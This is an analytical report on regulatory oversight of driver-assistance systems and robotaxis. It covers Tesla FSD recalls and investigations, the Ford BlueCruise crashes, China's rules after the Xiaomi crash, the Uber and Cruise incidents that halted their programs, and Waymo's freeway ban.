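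In the fourth of 24 requests in its July 2 letter, NHTSA asks about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already given to the agency. NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The agency asks for internal messages about why Tesla produced the document and who reviewed it, the test records behind it, and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes. The document is not public, and readers cannot tell from the title what it concluded or whether Tesla's managers agreed with it.

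The underlying records could help show when Tesla understood the limits of its cameras, and whether it learned about them from its own tests or from crashes. Tesla's answer was due by August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for this request and seven others, including those on individual crashes and software changes. No answer appears to have become public by early December.

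A public version may never appear. Tesla claimed confidentiality for the whole of an earlier answer, so NHTSA had no public version to release (*Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). In March 2026, Tesla asked for the same treatment of marked data on eight reported incidents. It argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) that competitors could learn from the data how its software works, what data its cars transmit and how it investigates incidents. These are ordinary commercial concerns, but outsiders would also need to know how Tesla investigates incidents to judge whether it learns from them.

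NHTSA is also examining what Tesla tells drivers. It listed 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a warning system has limited reliability, safety depends on drivers already suspecting that the software may fail in fog, and statements like these give them less reason to.

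### Rolling stops as a design choice

FSD's traffic violations have a longer official history, which begins with something Tesla did on purpose. On October 20, 2020, it sent a "rolling stop" function to owners in its early-access program. The function let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph without first coming to a complete stop. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this:

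1. The driver had the function enabled in the FSD settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It had detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
5. It had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Many human drivers do the same at an empty junction, and the conditions show that Tesla had considered the risk. But two of these conditions depended on the car detecting everyone nearby. A full stop is most useful when the car has missed someone, because it gives the software and the driver more time to detect that person.

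NHTSA met with Tesla about the function on January 10 and 19, 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars to disable it. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries, warranty claims or field reports connected with rolling stops. This is weak evidence that rolling stops were safe, because the test program had been much smaller a few months earlier, but it means that complaints and crash reports had given Tesla no reason to act. The function had been on the road for 15 months before NHTSA's objections led Tesla to withdraw it. Customers' driving contributed little to this correction, because Tesla had known from the start what the cars would do.

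### The recall of February 2023

A year later, on January 25, 2023, NHTSA raised broader concerns with Tesla about four kinds of FSD behavior and asked for a recall. Tesla agreed on February 7, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", a phrase it used again in the Autopilot recall that December. The recall covered all 362,758 cars that had the test version of FSD or were about to receive it. Fortune (2023) called it the most serious action regulators had yet taken against Tesla.

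Tesla and NHTSA described the problem differently. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) that FSD could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" in rare circumstances. One of these concerned the "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at certain stop signs. NHTSA (2023) wrote that cars might enter such junctions without coming to a complete stop. It also listed going straight ahead from a turn-only lane, entering a junction on a steady yellow light without due caution, and failing to adjust speed properly where the limit changed.

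Tesla had found 18 warranty claims, dating from May 2019 to September 2022, that might be related. It knew of no injuries or deaths. As with rolling stops, a regulator's request directly prompted the recall, though some owners had apparently reported problems years before. Tesla promised an over-the-air update within weeks that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers". It did not state in its recall report how much improvement it expected or how anyone would measure it.

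### Red lights and oncoming lanes

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, none of them fatal, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

Most of the reports fell into two groups. In the first, cars went through red lights. NHTSA had six company crash reports of this kind, four involving injuries, and 18 complaints and one media report of cars that misread a signal or failed to stop properly for it. In at least some of the crashes, the car seemed to have stopped completely at the red light and then driven into the junction. In the second group, cars entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite warning signs. NHTSA had two crash reports, 18 complaints and two media reports of this.

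Tesla relies on drivers to correct the car's mistakes. That is harder with these violations than with crashes into parked vehicles, which an attentive driver could often have seen coming. A driver waiting at a red light has no reason to expect the car to start moving. If it accelerates moderately, it covers about 13 feet in two seconds, so even an attentive driver may not brake before it reaches crossing traffic. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD's unexpected actions prevent drivers from supervising it effectively. If they do, stricter driver monitoring would not solve the problem.

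Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, NHTSA concluded that the fault might be repeatable. It understood that Tesla had since taken action at the junction, but did not say what Tesla had changed. A fault that recurs in one place is much easier to investigate, because engineers can go there and reproduce it, but a very narrow correction is also possible. If Tesla corrected the map of that junction, for example, cars could still misread similar lights elsewhere.

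By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44 in October, and had included railroad-crossing violations in its definition of the defect. Publicity probably accounts for some of the increase, as it did with false braking. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla how far its cars had driven with FSD on, which software and map versions were involved in each incident, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash.

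Tesla's replies show how slowly it could retrieve some of this information. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla had searched its records for words that might describe a traffic violation. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 results to check by hand, at about 300 a day, and said that many results from such searches were unrelated. For the incidents left after this check, it expected to prepare ten detailed answers a week. A company with a reliable automatic count of red lights run by FSD should not have had to depend so heavily on keywords, though a legal request requires more care than an engineer's search for training examples, and Tesla may have faster ways to find violations in its driving data.

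According to a February memo, NHTSA postponed the deadline for video and vehicle data to March 9 and the deadline for Tesla's tests and software changes to April 13. In April, Insurance Journal reported that NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings. The agency appears not to have upgraded or closed the case by early December 2026, 14 months after opening it.

### Which faults came back

The three official actions overlap:

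| Behavior | January 2022 recall | February 2023 recall | October 2025 investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping fully at stop signs | Yes, by design | Yes | Not listed |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane | No | Yes | Yes |
| Errors at traffic lights | No | Entering on yellow without due caution | Entering on red |
| Poor adjustment to speed limits | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Entering oncoming lanes or wrong-way roads | No | No | Yes |

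The clearest case of a fault reappearing in the official record involves turn-only lanes. In 2025 NHTSA had four crash reports, six complaints and one media report of cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane meant for going straight. The 2023 recall had covered going straight from a turn-only lane. The agency did not publish the software version for each incident, so the reports do not prove that the 2023 remedy failed. The investigation also covered about eight times as many cars as the recall, and a larger fleet can produce more reports even if each car makes fewer mistakes.

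Stop signs are a less certain case. Tesla disabled its deliberate rolling-stop function in 2022, but a year later NHTSA was again concerned about cars that did not stop fully. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Model 3 later ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, 82. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged but did not show whether it was FSD or Autopilot. Speed limits have also come up again, but only in a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA says in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) that it is evaluating the petition.

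The red-light crashes look more like a new fault, because misjudging a yellow light doesn't explain why a car would stop at a red light and then drive off while it is still red. Driving into oncoming lanes is also absent from the earlier recalls, although cars in the smaller fleet of that time may have done it without anyone reporting it to NHTSA.

Tesla presents successive versions of FSD as steady progress. Musk wrote that one update would "substantially reduce the need for driver attention". The company has also argued that because its fleet covers half a million miles every three and a half minutes, FSD can react safely to any situation, however strange or rare. But red lights are among the most ordinary things a car encounters, so a shortage of examples can hardly explain why FSD runs them. Tesla's broader statistics on FSD's safety are also disputed, including in a June letter from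 the Office of Senator Markey (2026). Even accurate totals might not show that a version crashes less overall but runs more red lights.

To show that each kind of error has become less common, Tesla would have to publish its rate per mile for each version. It may have similar data for poor visibility. NHTSA noticed that Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance, and asked what the company means by the term. Software engineers normally use it for something that worked in one version and broke in a later one. In the traffic-violation case, NHTSA has asked Tesla for the expected and actual effect of every relevant change. A March 2026 memo records an agreement that Tesla's answer will cover only versions called FSD (Supervised). Both recalls concerned FSD Beta, so the answer may not show whether the recall remedies worked.

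## Whether other carmakers learned from Tesla's crashes

Iterative deployment is easier to defend if companies learn from each other's failures, because then the public has to suffer each kind of crash only once. Tesla's rivals had a good opportunity to learn from its early crashes. In 2017, the NTSB published a detailed account of Joshua Brown's death. Several companies were already selling Level 2 systems by then, and others were preparing to.

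### The replies to the NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB sent Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo its 2017 recommendations on driver monitoring and on which roads the systems should be allowed to operate, according to a later letter reproduced by autoevolution. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW told the NTSB how their systems kept drivers engaged, and that the board found their answers acceptable. Most recipients answer such recommendations within 90 days, but Tesla still had not formally replied.

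In 2026 the NTSB's recommendation on driver monitoring was still open for all six companies. The board classed five companies' responses as acceptable and one as unacceptable, but the acceptable responses are weak evidence of learning. The European Transport Safety Council's *New concerns about over-reliance on driver assistance systems* quotes the NTSB as saying that the companies had explained "their current systems" and their efforts to reduce misuse, so a company could satisfy the board by describing a car it already made. All six had used torque on the steering wheel as their only measure of attention, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Tesla's rivals therefore shared the weakness that the board had criticized after Brown's death.

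Ford was not among the six companies that received the NTSB's recommendation. The NTSB explained that Ford made no Level 2 cars at the time, which was true in 2017. But NHTSA found that Ford had offered a hands-on Level 2 system since the 2019 model year, and the NTSB did not add Ford when it repeated the recommendation to the original six in 2020. The NTSB had also asked two trade associations to tell their members about restricting systems to suitable conditions, but it did not mention driver monitoring in that request.

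### General Motors' Super Cruise

General Motors put Super Cruise on sale in a Cadillac in 2017. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but only on highways that GM had mapped, and a camera tracked their head and eyes. The car therefore had both safeguards that the NTSB recommended that September.

GM could not have designed them in response to the recommendations, which came too late. In 2014, two years before Brown's death, it had already announced that it would sell Super Cruise. The crash may still have strengthened the case for the camera during the last year of development.

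GM also had its own reasons for caution, so Super Cruise is better evidence that a company can anticipate a failure than that it can learn from a rival's. The owner's manual for the 2008 Cadillac STS, reproduced by ManualsOnline, warned that the car's adaptive cruise control might not react to stopped vehicles, and that the car might accelerate toward one that suddenly appeared when the vehicle ahead changed lanes. Ten years later, a Tesla in Culver City did this and hit a fire engine.

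### How Autopilot differed from its rivals

During its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA asked other carmakers about their Level 2 systems and tested some of their cars. It compared six things:

- how much control the system had over the car
- the roads and conditions in which it would operate
- what it could detect and respond to
- how it kept the driver engaged
- how easily a driver could switch it on
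- what the company called it

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" based on this comparison. It criticized Autopilot's name as well as its weak monitoring, permissive design and resistance to manual steering. Rivals generally used words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply that the driver and the software work together. NHTSA thought "Autopilot" suggested that the driver was not in control.

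The comparison shows that rivals had made more cautious choices than Tesla by 2024, but not why. Some may have studied Tesla's crashes, while others may have feared lawsuits or never planned anything as ambitious. NHTSA's summary does not name the rivals or describe how their systems changed after 2016. Their systems could also have been better than Tesla's and still not good.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, had judged the industry against a fixed standard six weeks earlier. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine carmakers. None earned the top rating of "good". PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) gives some of the results by name:

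| Rating | Systems |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Lexus Teammate with Advanced Drive |
| Marginal | GM Super Cruise; Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-Link |
| Poor | 11 systems, including Ford BlueCruise, Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2, Tesla Autopilot and FSD (Beta) |

To be rated good, a system had to monitor the driver's gaze and hands, give several kinds of increasingly urgent alerts, and involve the driver in automatic lane changes, among other things. The institute also checked whether the system would operate with seat belts unfastened or emergency braking switched off. Business2Community reported that only the Lexus, GM and Nissan ProPILOT 2.0 systems met all of those requirements.

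By this standard, most of the industry had not adopted what the NTSB had been recommending for more than six years. David Harkey, the institute's president, thought software updates could correct many of the shortcomings. A second round of ratings would show whether companies made those updates, but IIHS does not appear to have published one. The NTSB later wrote that IIHS had rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other systems, but this is weak praise because 11 of the 14 systems had the lowest grade.

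### Two BlueCruise crashes in eight days

Ford introduced BlueCruise in the 2021 model year. Its hands-free mode works only on approved highways with ramps instead of junctions, and a camera on the steering column monitors the driver's eyes and head. Ford had adopted, at least in outline, the two safeguards the NTSB had asked Tesla for. Yet in early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing three people.

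The first crash happened on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, on the evening of February 24. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the center lane. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford swerved around the Honda, but the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered away.

The driver had been following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the car's central screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of no more than 0.4 seconds each. The monitoring software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It alerted drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count.

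At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, the second Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. It hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. Newsday reported in March 2026 that she was awaiting trial for homicide while driving under the influence.

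In her case, the camera recorded that she was looking at the windshield for five seconds. But an image taken two seconds before impact showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car. Whenever he looked at a phone held there, the software recorded that he was looking at the road.

### What the camera missed

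Ford's camera measured where a driver was looking, but it could not detect whether the driver had noticed a stopped car. Ford's software accepted a glance of a fraction of a second, like the one in the San Antonio crash, much as Tesla's had accepted a touch on the wheel.

Ford could have set stricter rules for the same type of camera. The NTSB compared the system with the criteria that Euro NCAP, a European safety-rating program, now applies to cars seeking its top ratings:

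| Test of attention | Ford system in the crashes | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away continuously | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short glances away | Not added together | Detected after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to restart the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated glances |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

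These criteria date from October 2025, so Ford could not have designed a 2022 car to meet them, but they show how much the settings matter. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, more than enough to count as distracted under the European rule. Another alert might not have saved anyone, since he had already received two in those 30 seconds, the second eight seconds before the crash. A stricter system could have responded to the pattern by slowing the car.

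### Why the cars did not slow down

The software worked as Ford had designed it to. According to the NTSB, the adaptive cruise control in BlueCruise did not slow the car at speeds above 65 mph for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph. Ford had accepted that the system would miss some hazards so that it would not brake falsely for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention the speed threshold.

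Emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars. In Philadelphia, the car detected the Elantra from combined radar and camera readings 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to apply the brakes. Ford told the NTSB that it would not have expected emergency braking systems of the time to respond at night and at highway speed.

Ford let drivers use hands-free mode at up to 80 mph. Between about 65 and 80 mph, cruise control did not respond to stopped vehicles, and emergency braking could not be relied on to detect them at night. That left the driver's attention as the main protection, but a driver could pass the monitoring camera's checks while paying little attention.

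Ford acted on two fairly easy lessons from Tesla's crashes by monitoring drivers with a camera and restricting the roads where its system could be used. It did not apply the harder lesson, that a system should not depend on attention its monitoring cannot ensure, which helps explain why a failure so well documented at Tesla happened again at Ford. Ford could have applied that lesson without new sensors by limiting hands-free driving to speeds at which the car would slow for a stopped vehicle. Customers would have disliked this limit, because a car doing 60 mph on a 70 mph highway is slow and may itself be a hazard. Ford could instead have made the monitoring stricter at high speed.

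Industry practice probably made the choice feel safe. Ford told investigators that its way of weighing false detections was consistent with other companies' practice. NHTSA had also judged Tesla against its rivals in 2017. If companies measure themselves against one another, a shared weakness can last a long time.

### The response at Ford

NHTSA opened an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise on April 25, 2024, the day it closed its Autopilot analysis. In January 2025 it upgraded the case, which covers 129,222 Mach-Es. By then it had found 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving BlueCruise or Ford's hands-on system. Many of the crashes had other causes, but in four more a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane.

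The reports without a crash are more relevant to the question of learning. Among them, NHTSA found a trend of customers saying that cruise control had not reacted to a stopped or slow vehicle, forcing them to brake hard. Real use had repeatedly exposed the weakness without hurting anyone. NHTSA did not say how many of these reports reached Ford before February 2024, so it is unclear whether the company missed a warning. But the customers were describing a limit that Ford's engineers had chosen, and a company may not treat such a complaint as new information.

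In June 2025 NHTSA sent Ford 25 questions, including requests for internal documents and a history of software changes, according to TechCrunch's *Feds question Ford in hands-free driving investigation*. NHTSA's 18-month target for this stage passed in July 2026, and the agency does not appear to have closed the case or obtained a recall by early December.

The NTSB finished its own investigation on March 31, 2026. It attributed both crashes to drivers relying too much on the automation, and the Philadelphia crash also to alcohol. It criticized Ford for letting drivers turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set their speed up to 20 mph over the limit, even with the optional speed-limiting function on. The board recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise use, limit speeding, and make its driver monitoring count repeated short glances and recognize phones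 in the driver's line of sight.

Both recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, although Ford can update many existing ones wirelessly. Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers had been drinking, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. For existing cars, Ford advertises updates beginning in fall 2025 and summer 2026. The listed improvements include longer stretches of hands-free driving and steadier lane keeping, but not changes to driver monitoring or the handling of stopped vehicles. The list is on a page written for customers, which may omit safety changes. If Ford made none, the updates gave drivers more time to become inattentive without adding protection against inattention.

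### China after the Xiaomi crash

Chinese regulators reacted much faster to a crash in China. On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) near Tongling with its driver assistance on, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. Caixin Global (2025) reported that roadworks had diverted the lanes. The driver took over only seconds before the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h and caught fire, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Three university students died. Officials had not blamed Xiaomi at that point.

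On April 16, 18 days after the crash, China's industry ministry met about 60 car industry representatives. It told companies not to describe Level 2 systems with terms such as "autonomous driving", and to test software updates rigorously and get approval for them, according to Caixin Global. Companies would also need approval for beta tests with customers and could no longer offer features that move a car with nobody inside (newmobility.news, 2025, *China drastically tightens screws on autonomous driving*). The following week, two industry bodies urged carmakers to improve their warnings and stop exaggerating (The Star, 2025, *China sets ‘critical’ rules to corral safe self-driving EVs*).

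The crash was only one reason for these rules. In February, a month before it, two Chinese regulators had issued a notice on vehicle approvals, recalls and software updates. The law firm CMS summarized it as requiring companies to test updates sufficiently and define the limits of their systems. The crash gave officials a reason to enforce the policy firmly and extend it. In August they published draft rules that would also require robust driver monitoring and ban marketing that implies a car drives itself (CGTN, 2025).

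Several of these measures match recommendations US investigators made in Tesla's case or address problems they criticized. Chinese officials may have drawn on that record, though they could have reached the same conclusions from crashes in China. Every carmaker selling in China had to respond, including those that had never had a fatal crash.

Requiring approval before release also restricts iterative deployment. It would have hindered Tesla's faulty FSD update of October 2021, but perhaps also the quick correction. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how quickly officials can approve an urgent fix and how many bad updates they catch.

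### How lessons passed between companies

Public accident reports were the most detailed source on Tesla's crashes available to its competitors. An engineer at Ford could read how often Brown touched the wheel and why the NTSB considered this a poor measure of attention. But the reports appear a year or two after a crash and cover very few crashes, and nobody is required to act on them.

Crash reports to NHTSA are more numerous but less informative. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 reports, about 85 percent of the total, while nine carmakers filed fewer than ten each. Tesla's share of crashes cannot be that large, because more than half of the 2023 models from companies that make most American cars could steer and control their speed at the same time. Most of the difference probably comes from data links between cars and their makers. Tesla learned of 83 percent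 of its reported crashes from data its cars sent. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB called.

Ford's cars sent driving data to the company, but the data didn't show whether an air bag had gone off. A carmaker that doesn't know about its own crashes will struggle to notice that they resemble a rival's. Carmakers also cannot learn much from rivals' redacted crash reports.

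Suppliers could pass lessons from one carmaker to another, since several may buy the same camera or radar, but there is little public evidence that they did. In the BlueCruise investigations, Ford needed a special tool from its monitoring system's supplier just to read the recordings. Shared parts can spread a weakness as easily as a fix, as happened when Mobileye's image software failed to recognize the sides of trailers.

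Ratings and regulation reach more companies, but in the United States they arrived late. IIHS published its first safeguard ratings nine days after the Philadelphia crash. In 2020, the NTSB had asked NHTSA and SAE International, a standards body, to develop performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE showed little interest, NHTSA was still doing research in late 2025, and no standard followed. In 2025 NHTSA also dropped a plan to propose that cars record more data about their Level 2 systems. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

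NHTSA has made one rule that deals directly with stopped vehicles. From September 2029, most new cars in the United States must be able to avoid a stationary car at speeds up to 62 mph, by day or night, and must at least begin emergency braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB estimated that a car travelling at 74 mph, roughly the speed in San Antonio, would hit a stationary car at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It estimated that this would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

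## Why single incidents stopped robotaxi programs

No authority took Autopilot off the road after the 14 deaths that NHTSA counted in its review, or BlueCruise after the three deaths in San Antonio and Philadelphia. But Uber stopped its robotaxi test cars in every city the day after one killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its right to run driverless cars in California 22 days after one dragged an injured woman along a street in 2023. Uber later sold its program, and GM stopped funding Cruise's.

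Most robotaxi crashes don't stop a program. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) counted 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a highly automated system had been driving within the previous 30 seconds. Many were minor and caused by someone else. In 94 percent of the sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, for instance, the other vehicle hit the automated one. An explanation therefore has to show how the few incidents that stopped a program differed from these crashes and from the fatal Level 2 crashes.

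### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software approached at about 45 mph, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to supervise.

According to the NTSB, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

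At that point, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. It expected the operator to step in, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

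The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

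That left Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's weak supervision. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in late 2017, which let it run more cars. It rarely checked video of its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

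Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Testing on public roads had therefore exposed the gap in the software many times before Herzberg's death, but Uber had not fixed it.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Uber stopped all public-road testing on March 19, and Arizona's governor ordered a suspension in that state a week later. Uber resumed testing on December 20, but only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that alerted supervisors to inattention. The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Engineers had removed the one-second delay and changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's movement history when its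 classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer, in December 2020.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car had just begun to brake when it hit her at about 19 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to analyze the crash, concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her either.

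The car stopped, but then moved again. Just before impact, its lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly recorded a side collision. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from accepting the position. The car drove forward, reaching 7.7 mph, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. It stopped for good only after the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

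The next day, Cruise briefed city, state and federal officials. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate the briefings, found that Cruise had told more than 100 employees about the dragging before the meetings. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators, describes a plan to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Nobody mentioned the dragging to NHTSA or the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A poor internet connection probably kept both agencies from seeing the end of the video clearly, and the DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video that afternoon and asked about the car's second movement.

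The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, a fixation on correcting news stories that had left out the Nissan, and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. But it did not interview the regulators, and two employees said a colleague was relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Luu, a software engineer, argued in a commentary on the findings that the conduct the firm condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was perhaps more open than most.

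The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and within days the company paused its driverless cars in every city. On November 2 it filed a recall for 950 driving systems and issued an update that would have kept the car still after the first stop. GM replaced almost all of Cruise's managers and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024).

The penalties were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM spent on Cruise. Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million from the California Public Utilities Commission, Fortune (2024) reported. It offered $75,000, and the two sides settled for $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that left out that a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise also admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. In December 2024, GM said it would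 stop funding the robotaxi business because of growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

### Waymo's trouble with closed freeways

Alphabet's Waymo has faced several restrictions and recalls without shutting down. In 2026 its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis*). ABC7 San Francisco reported at least 13 such incidents in *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled more than 3,800 cars for a software update (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It had already issued five recalls (Popa, 2026, *Waymo issues its sixth recall*).

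The correction did not last. In November, after Waymo returned to freeways, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars repeatedly entering places where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the ban would remain until Waymo showed it had taken effective corrective action.

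Waymo told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways*) that the incidents on US 101 had involved no collisions or injuries, but it still suspended freeway rides throughout the country. It had offered them in five areas, three of them in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California's order did not apply (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

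Waymo then issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. At the end of November, one of the recalls still had no remedy (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The DMV's action was unusual because it followed a pattern of near misses, before anyone was hurt. Earlier in the year, a Waymo car had struck a student in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB and NHTSA both opened investigations in response, but Waymo's service continued.

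### Who has the power to halt

Robotaxis and Level 2 cars go through the same federal recall process, but state law treats them very differently. NHTSA sets standards for vehicles, while states decide who may operate them on public roads. In a Level 2 car, the operator is a licensed person, and a state can revoke that person's licence without affecting the software. When software does the driving, a state can apply its power over drivers to the company.

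| Vehicles | Permission needed before use | How an authority can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 cars | None | NHTSA seeks a recall, or orders one after finding a defect |
| Robotaxis in California | DMV permits to test and deploy; separate permission from the utilities commission to charge fares | The DMV suspends or restricts a permit, immediately if safety requires it |
| Uber's test cars in Arizona in 2018 | None, if a person was aboard | The governor directed the state transportation department to suspend testing |

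California's process also puts the burden of proof on the company. The DMV told Cruise to stop until it showed that it had corrected the deficiencies. In a federal investigation, NHTSA gathers the evidence while the cars normally stay in use, as they did throughout its Autopilot case.

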